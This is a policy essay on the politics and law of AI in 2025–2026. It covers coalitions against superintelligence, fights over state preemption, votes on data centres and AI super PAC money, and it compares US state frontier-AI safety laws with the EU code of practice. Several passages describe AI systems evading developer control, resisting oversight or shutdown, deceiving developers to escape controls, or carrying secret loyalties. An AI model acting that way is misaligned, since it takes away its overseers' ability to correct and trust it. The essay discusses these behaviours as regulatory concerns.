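| Superintelligence statement | AI scientists, religious figures, celebrities, politicians and broadcasters of left and right | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Mainly loss of control, with some power concentration | Since October 2025, though signing required no further action |
| Opposition to preemption | State officials, child-safety groups, unions, AI safety groups, populist Republicans | Let states keep their own AI laws | Mainly present harms and corporate power | Through two fights in 2025; some members joined forces again in 2026 |
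| Data-centre campaigns | Residents, environmental organisers, many Democratic candidates | Block or restrict local construction | Mainly present harms, with some corporate power | Years in some places, with a peak in November 2026 |
| Pro-human declaration and assembly | Unions, religious groups, AI safety groups, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon | Stronger safeguards and human control | Both | Since March 2026, with an open split over China |

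### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The first condition addresses the fear of losing control. The second would apply even if scientists were certain that the system could be controlled, so it gives people who mainly fear its owners a reason to sign. An introductory note lists lost jobs, lost freedom and human extinction among the concerns without ranking them.

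The right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the statement. Gizmodo reported that Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden, and Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, also signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and counted five Nobel laureates among them. More than 70,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

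The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would measure public support. That probably made it easier to sign, since Bannon and Rice would be unlikely to agree on either.

Many of the same people supported *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026, which the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate. The declaration bridges the two frames by including both in its 33 principles, which are grouped under five headings. "Keeping Humans in Charge" covers off-switches and a ban on racing to superintelligence, while "Avoiding Concentration of Power" covers monopolies, bailouts and sharing the wealth that AI creates.

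Some critics of warnings about superintelligence endorsed the declaration, including Meredith Whittaker, who thinks such warnings divert attention from corporate power, and Daron Acemoglu, who thinks they help the industry attract investment. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone regardless of who owns it, also endorsed the declaration. The organisations behind it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the campaign group PauseAI.

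However, people can endorse a list of principles without choosing between them. The declaration calls for overseers with real authority to prohibit dangerous systems, and also says that major decisions about AI need democratic support. Its endorsers have not had to decide who should appoint the overseers. One of them, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before becoming policy.

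### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years, which is known as federal preemption. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, and 17 Republican governors later did too. Child-safety groups, unions, AI safety groups such as Encode, and Bannon also campaigned against it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, who supported preemption. She then abandoned the compromise because she thought it would let technology companies keep exploiting children, musicians and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed.

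Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Toscano and Stone (2026) describe the order in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption.

Each of the coalition's members wanted to protect a different kind of state law, so they did not need to agree on what was wrong with AI. A parent could care about chatbots that harm teenagers, a musician about cloned voices, and a safety researcher about testing the largest models. A governor might care mainly about keeping power away from Washington. The victory is therefore weak evidence that either framing persuaded anyone.

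It is also unclear whether the coalition could agree on a federal law. Blackburn later released her own proposal, whose name includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". She had opposed banning state laws while offering little in return, but she was willing to consider national rules. Other members might reject any national law that prevented states from going further.

In Britain, the two framings attracted separate alliances. In 2025 Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, campaigned with musicians including Elton John to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used for training. Her campaign was mostly about companies taking creators' work. The Lords voted for her proposals several times, but the government passed its bill without them. Meanwhile the group ControlAI, which was campaigning about superintelligence, recruited more than 100 parliamentarians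 from several parties to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The two campaigns asked for different laws, so neither needed the other's argument.

### The campaigns against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that they chose bans or other restrictions in all but one. Ohio, which Trump has won three times, voted on 21 of the measures. Granville and Piqua approved outright bans, while Defiance and Conneaut banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power.

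Voters worried about electricity, water, land and noise. Some campaigns began long before the current alarm about AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes a fight over utility costs and pollution that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

In Texas, campaigners also objected to who was getting public money. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, complained that the people closing schools for lack of money "are also giving billions to data centers", as Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state about $3.3 billion. This objection is a mild version of the power-concentration framing, because it presents companies as influential enough to take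 money from public services.

People can raise any of these objections without having a view on whether AI could escape human control. The opposition to a giant Meta data centre in Zeewolde, in the Netherlands, makes this clearer because it predates ChatGPT. A local party that opposed the data centre came first in the 2022 municipal election, and Meta dropped the project that summer. Residents near Santiago in Chile fought a planned Google data centre over its water use, and in 2024 a court partly reversed its permit.

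People who fear loss of control can gain allies from these campaigns, but perhaps not for long. A company refused permission in one town can build in another, so local bans slow AI development only if enough places adopt them. A company could also satisfy many residents by paying for its own power supply and using less water, and then train the same models, much as the nuclear powers kept testing underground after 1963.

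### Politicians who use both framings

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, warns about both loss of control and concentrated power. In a September 2026 interview, he asked whether people really wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" (quoted in Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The same month, he told AI chief executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates "who are fighting for serious guardrails on AI".

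Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quoted a warning from the launch that combined the two framings by saying that humanity's future was at stake and that nobody should let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". The bill allied Sanders with staff at leading AI companies, whose executives he attacks. Its endorsers included a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thought the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe".

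Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, one of which covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Such a system would be dangerous whether it acted for itself or for a group planning a coup, so this definition addresses fears of both loss of control and power concentration.

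The bill's other definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is much wider than the definition in the 2025 statement, which describes superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Someone who signed the statement could reasonably oppose the bill because it might ban systems that are useful and fairly easy to control.

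The bill would also create a cabinet-level department to approve advanced AI and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department but could not overrule it. People who fear an overly powerful president could therefore see the department as a danger, since presidents choose the heads of such departments.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also uses both framings. Toscano and Stone quote him saying that AI "is operating to install a rich and powerful elite". In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal testing. The dangers it lists include a "loss-of-control scenario", such as an AI system resisting oversight or shutdown.

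### Is a shared opponent enough?

On 15 September 2026 Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute organised in Washington. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Bannon said Americans were "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". The next day Elizabeth Warren, another senator on the left, backed a pause on advanced AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*.

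*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon wanted opposite policies on China. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying the party chips and access to American technology. A government might threaten a quarantine to obtain a treaty, but neither man proposed that. If Bannon sees AI as a contest with China, he has a reason to reject any pause that binds the United States.

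Critics on the left and right both oppose the big AI companies but disagree about which party the companies favor. Progressives often describe technology billionaires as allies of Trump. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), the columnist Joel Kotkin agrees that a handful of companies are becoming too powerful but stresses that the industry leans Democratic, citing a report that employees of leading AI firms had given almost ten times as much to Democrats as to Republicans. If each side thinks the companies are allied with the other, the two may agree to weaken the companies and still distrust each other's laws.

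The coalition against preemption had a wider range of aims but achieved more, because all its members wanted senators to cast the same vote. Sanders and Bannon share an opponent and some general principles, but they have no joint bill. A specific demand seems to hold an alliance together better than a common enemy. This conclusion rests on only a few cases, and the coalition against preemption had the easier task, because blocking a law in Congress usually takes less agreement than passing one.

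### What voters mean by "control"

Nearly all these campaigns use the word "control", but not always in the same sense. In Betz (2026), *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, voters' concerns include "local control", a community's power to decide what companies build there. The first principle of the pro-human declaration says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A nurse could apply that principle to the software that plans her shifts.

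Researchers usually use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that no one can correct or stop the AI systems themselves. If a company builds perfectly obedient AI and a town cannot stop the company from opening a data centre, researchers would say humans are still in control, while the town's residents might say they have lost control.

Opinion polls can hide this difference. A poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found that Americans preferred human control to speed by eight to one. But the question offered a choice between human control with accountability and speed with minimal regulation. Someone could choose the first option because they wanted companies to pay for the harm they cause, without having thought about a system that resists shutdown.

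Voters do take seriously the risk of AI acting on its own. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 69% wanted major penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% wanted them for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Voters may see a rogue system as one more dangerous product whose maker should be penalized, though this is an inference, since neither survey asked people what they meant by control. This view would explain why voters can support the same safeguards as researchers while having a much less extreme danger in mind.

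### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors paid for much of the campaigning on both sides of the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million of AI industry money on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. A critic of corporate power could therefore object to both networks while agreeing with Public First about safety rules.

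The networks spent the most on June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, ran. The table shows that race and four competitive contests in November.

| Race | Leading the Future and other pro-industry groups | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher (Democrat) |
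| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Sam Forstag (Democrat) |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Jared Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Pete Ricketts |

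Bores's defeat was not a clear victory for the industry, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In South Carolina, Andrews used the industry's support against her opponent, calling her "Data Center Darline".

Leading the Future became more cautious after the summer. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it had $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to anger from both parties. In October Sam Altman, whose company's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

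The midterm results do not show that voters chose candidates for their views on AI regulation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that most Republicans lost, regardless of which network had backed them. In Florida, the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by Public First. A general swing towards Democrats explains that result more easily than a backlash against AI companies does.

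The $250 million that the industry reportedly wasted combines AI and cryptocurrency spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of it to the crypto industry, including $64 million spent in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Brown had made data centres central to his campaign in Ohio and called his opponent "the face of data centers", so AI as an issue may have helped him win. But he was also a well-known former senator running in a good year for his party.

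The local votes on data centres are better evidence of public opinion, because voters were deciding a question instead of choosing between parties. They show opposition to data centres and their costs, but none of the 41 measures covered whether companies should develop superintelligence or how large those companies should be.

Democrats may still treat the results as permission to investigate the industry. After the election, Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

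### Refusals to cooperate

Some critics of AI companies have refused to join campaigns led by people who fear loss of control. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues publicly rejected the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. They too wanted regulation and accused AI companies of centralising power, but they thought the letter promoted longtermism and ignored people AI was already harming.

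The AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, did not endorse the pro-human declaration. They may have refused or never considered it. But their absence suggests that adding a section on concentrated power was not enough to bring in every prominent critic, even if it helped to attract Whittaker and Acemoglu.

### Could populism make the dangers worse?

Other objections come from people who want stronger safety rules but dislike campaigns against "oligarchs". Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic, raises such an objection in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), published in the French journal Le Grand Continent. He welcomes the public's new interest in AI safety and thinks Congress urgently needs to act. But he believes much of the debate has shifted from the most critical problems to anger at symbols, such as data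 centres and individual executives.

Botvinick fears that this anger could bring to power people who would use AI to dominate everyone else. He is also worried about power concentration, but he sees future rulers, not companies, as the main danger. This fits nonplus's estimate that most of the risk of a small group taking over involves a head of government. A leader elected to punish technology companies could seize their systems and face little resistance from voters who already hated the owners.

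Botvinick writes in a personal capacity, but he works for one of the companies that populists attack, so he has an interest in where the anger is directed. The midterms also provide little support for his prediction so far, because much of the anger helped Democrats running against the party of a president who had resisted stricter oversight of AI. But one election is weak evidence of whom angry voters will support if AI takes many more jobs.

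There is more evidence for the fear that populism will polarise the issue. In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) reported Newsweek's scores for members of Congress, which run from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. By late October, AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Republican voters could come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, as happened with the Green New Deal.

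So far the division is stronger in Congress than among the public. Newsweek found no equally clear division in members' overall scores on AI. Voters in Ohio towns approved restrictions on data centres, while their Republican politicians mostly favoured building them. Conservatives can also listen to allies on their own side, such as Hawley, Bannon and the Institute for Family Studies.

Populists can reply that Congress did little about AI while the public was calm. Whether their anger would strengthen an authoritarian depends partly on what they ask for. The pro-human declaration says decisions about AI's role in society should not be made by "unilateral corporate or government decree". A campaign that kept to that principle would have to oppose a president who took over AI companies, even if he did it in the name of defeating the oligarchs.

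## What has each framing won in law?

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and all three laws name loss of control, but not concentrated power, as a danger. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators and courts have limited the power of AI companies, employers and governments, but mostly one practice at a time.

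A law's wording does not prove that a framing caused it. Legislators may name loss of control because campaigners warned them about it, because companies already test for it, or because they copied another state's bill. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois then adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, so counting the three laws as separate victories would overstate what is closer to a single choice of wording.

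### What counts as a catastrophe

The table compares the three laws with SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its sources are the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and, for Illinois, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

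| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Loss of control | Covered in part, but not by name | Named | Named | Named |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
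| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three laws that passed put most of their duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With more efficient training, a very capable model can fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations (the calculations used to train it), so SB 53 requires a state department to review the definition every year.

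Under all three laws, a catastrophe must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things. It gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

If a model escaped from its developer's computers and caused a blackout that did $2 billion of damage, all three laws would cover it. If a chief executive instead used an obedient model to plan lobbying, win over officials and gain control of government contracts, and nobody died, the laws would not treat this as a catastrophe, even if the company's control became permanent.

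A secret loyalty would also be hard to fit into the definitions. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. A model that its developer had built to deceive everyone else would not meet that test. Someone could argue that it evades its users' control, but it would still have to contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

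The laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This is a large gap if, as nonplus thinks, most of the risk of a small group taking over involves a head of government. But it doesn't show that legislators were unconcerned, because states have little authority over what the federal government lawfully does.

### More explicit wording, weaker duties

SB 1047's list of critical harms didn't use the phrase "loss of control", but the bill would have done more to prevent a loss of control than SB 53 does. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control. The developer also could not have released the model or deployed it internally if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause critical harm.

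SB 53 imposes neither duty. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law does not require developers to reduce the risks they find. The law sets no minimum standard, but the state can fine a company that doesn't apply a safeguard it promised, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

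The change followed a review by a group of experts that Newsom convened after the veto. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. One draft of SB 53 also included yearly audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* explains that the delay would have given the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators later removed the audits, as the versions of the bill on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

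New York's law also became weaker. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omitted outside audits and whistleblower protection. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to JD Supra.

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53 does. For a model that took $1 billion of computation to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company it counts as large. The comparison is not exact, because SB 1047 reserved these penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 also penalises missing documents.

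The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* restored the audits. It gives auditors access to unredacted documents, bars them from having a financial interest in the developer, and forbids the developer from tying the auditors' pay to the result. But the auditors check whether the company has met the act's requirements, which mostly means following its own framework. They would probably look for secret loyalties only if the company had promised to look for them itself.

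### Provisions that check or spread power

Some parts of these laws would also help against concentrated power. All three require large developers to report to a state agency, normally every three months, summarizing any catastrophic risks they have assessed in models used internally. Officials learn something about systems that the public cannot see. But the summaries are confidential, and a company would not have to mention that its executives were using an unreleased model to gain political influence.

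Whistleblower protection could bring such plans to light, though SB 53 protects fewer people than SB 1047 would have. The vetoed bill covered all of a developer's employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53 covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, as does Illinois's law. If a Californian engineer with other duties discovered that an executive was planting a secret loyalty, SB 53's protection would not apply, though the state's general whistleblower law might protect the engineer for reporting a crime.

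New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to sell shares, so this rule may soon reveal little about who owns them. Federal securities law, however, already requires most holders of more than 5% of a public company to identify themselves.

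California's plan for public computing capacity, CalCompute, is the clearest attempt to spread power. SB 1047 included it, and the bill's opening findings said that academic researchers and start-ups, as well as large companies, should have access to computing power. SB 53 kept the plan and provides for 14 advisers, three of them from labour organisations, to design a publicly owned computing platform. However, this part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it, and it requires only a design, due by 1 January 2027. A similar plan in Illinois, ILCompute, was part of a bill that went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026 and stalled there, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026).

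None of these laws shares the wealth that AI creates. New York and Illinois charge large developers a fee, but it only covers the cost of administering the rules.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines danger more broadly. It makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble mentions problems in controlling AI and aligning it with human intent, but the main text does not single out loss of control.

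The code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the act, as its chairs explain in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page. A provider that signs the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
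- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Fundamental rights were more prominent in early drafts. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the third draft moved them from the core list to a second category, which providers need to address only if they identify such a risk in their model. The drafters argued that a developer cannot foresee everything other companies will do with a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products with it should be responsible.

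Concentration of power is also in the second category. The code's appendix lists it as one example of other risks for providers to consider. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that these examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. The drafters' reason for moving fundamental rights applies poorly here. A company that sells recruitment software can check whether it discriminates, but it cannot assess how much power the developer of the underlying model has gained, which the developer is in a better position to do.

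The rest of the AI Act does more to limit power. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, the collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. It also restricts how police use live facial recognition. These rules limit what governments and employers can do with AI even when it works as intended.

### Laws and cases about concentrated power

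The table lists prominent examples of other measures that limit someone's power over people or markets. It is a selection, so it cannot show what share of such proposals succeeds.

| Measure | Whose power it limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US antitrust case against Google | A dominant search company that also sells AI | Judge ordered remedies in September 2025 |
| California's AB 325 | Companies that fix prices through shared software | Signed in October 2025 |
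| California's SB 7 | Employers that use software to discipline or dismiss workers | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Delivery and taxi platforms that manage workers by algorithm | Adopted in 2024; countries had until 2 December 2026 to implement it |
| New York's One Fair Price Act | Retailers that use personal data to charge customers different prices | Passed by both chambers in 2026 |
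| Local measures on data centres | Companies that want to build them | Voters approved 40 of 41 in November 2026 |

Legislators or voters approved four of these six, counting the local measures as one. A court imposed another, and a governor vetoed the last.

The Google case is the most direct example of a court limiting an AI company's market power. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. His remedies barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and made it share some search data with competitors. The growth of AI led him to extend the ban on exclusive deals to Google's AI assistant, Gemini. But he did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because he thought AI companies were already becoming serious competitors in search.

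In New York, unions and the attorney general backed the One Fair Price Act, according to O'Donnell & Associates' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary*. The firm, which lobbies in the state capital, expected the governor's office to discuss changes that would address industry concerns.

All six measures address power that someone already has over workers, customers, residents or competitors. None defines an entrenched takeover by a small group and requires developers to guard against it, as the state laws do for loss of control. The six measures may therefore do more about the power-concentration framing's milder concerns than about its most extreme one, since a company that cannot fix prices or dismiss workers by algorithm could still develop AI with a secret loyalty.

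### Why is loss of control easier to put in a safety law?

Catastrophic harms are easier to define than excessive power. A court can establish that 51 people died, but it would struggle to say when a company has gained too much influence over a government. An objection has to fit the harms that the law recognises, as it did under the trade rules that governed GM crops. However, legislators can limit power without measuring it directly, by banning a practice such as social scoring or by setting a threshold for ownership, as New York did. The problem of definition is therefore a better explanation for why laws about power are piecemeal than for why the safety laws leave power out. It also cannot explain why SB 1047 failed, since that bill's critical harms were nearly as concrete as those in SB 53.

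Cost explains that failure better. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory and more uniform. The version that passed left out the duties that would have cost most, such as outside audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York reduced its penalties before its law was final. Laws that broke up companies or taxed their profits would cost them far more, so we would expect stronger resistance. Illinois is an exception, because its legislators added audits to the Californian model and still passed the bill easily.

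Party politics may also matter. The Illinois House passed SB 315, an AI safety law, by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Republican leaders in both chambers co-sponsored it, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. New York's One Fair Price Act, a law on pricing, passed the Senate by only 39 to 21 and the Assembly by 100 to 42. The safety law therefore won 91% of the vote in the Illinois Senate, while the pricing law won 65% in the New York Senate.

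That difference is weak evidence because the votes took place in different states, and New York's legislators could have split over retailers' objections to the cost as easily as over arguments about inequality. Party conflict also cannot explain the Californian vetoes, because a Democratic legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 7 before a Democratic governor rejected them.

Older laws also account for some of the imbalance. American antitrust law dates from 1890, and states regulated employers and landlords long before language models existed. Lawyers can apply these laws to AI without a new statute. No older law dealt with a machine that evades its developer's control, so legislators who wanted to address that danger had to name it in new laws. Counting only new AI laws therefore understates the protection people have against concentrated power, though much of the older law was not designed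 for companies that can replace their workers with AI.

### Would SB 1047 have entrenched the largest companies?

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both expressed concern about power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opens with a warning from current and former AI company employees about both "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" and loss of control. Opponents, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and developers of open models. If they were right, a law meant to prevent loss of control would have left the largest companies with fewer competitors.

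The bill's text gives only limited support to the claim about start-ups. The bill covered new models only if their training cost more than $100 million. A company that spent less could still have been covered, mainly if it spent more than $10 million adapting a model that the bill already covered and used enough computation to do so.

The argument about open models is stronger. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models did not cause critical harm, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot control what others do with them. A company like Meta might therefore have stopped publishing its best models. Start-ups and universities that used those models for free would then have had to buy access from one of the large developers. Nobody knows whether this would have happened, because the bill never took effect.

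The large companies' response to SB 1047 is evidence against the theory that they wanted the bill to protect them from smaller rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Companies can oppose a rule that would help them against smaller rivals if they would prefer no rule at all, but anyone who calls the bill regulatory capture still has to explain why most of its supposed beneficiaries fought it.

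Legislators' support also weakened during the debate. The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. By the end of August, after amendments, the final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Kris Yotam's wiki.

One of Newsom's objections in his veto message was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of the argument about entrenchment. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. SB 53's lighter duties therefore seem to explain his change of position better than the range of models it covers, although he also had the working group's report by then.

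The findings in SB 53 call for "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and that concern can explain why the law exempts those companies from most of its duties. But it cannot explain why legislators dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models altogether, since they could have kept all three for the largest developers alone.
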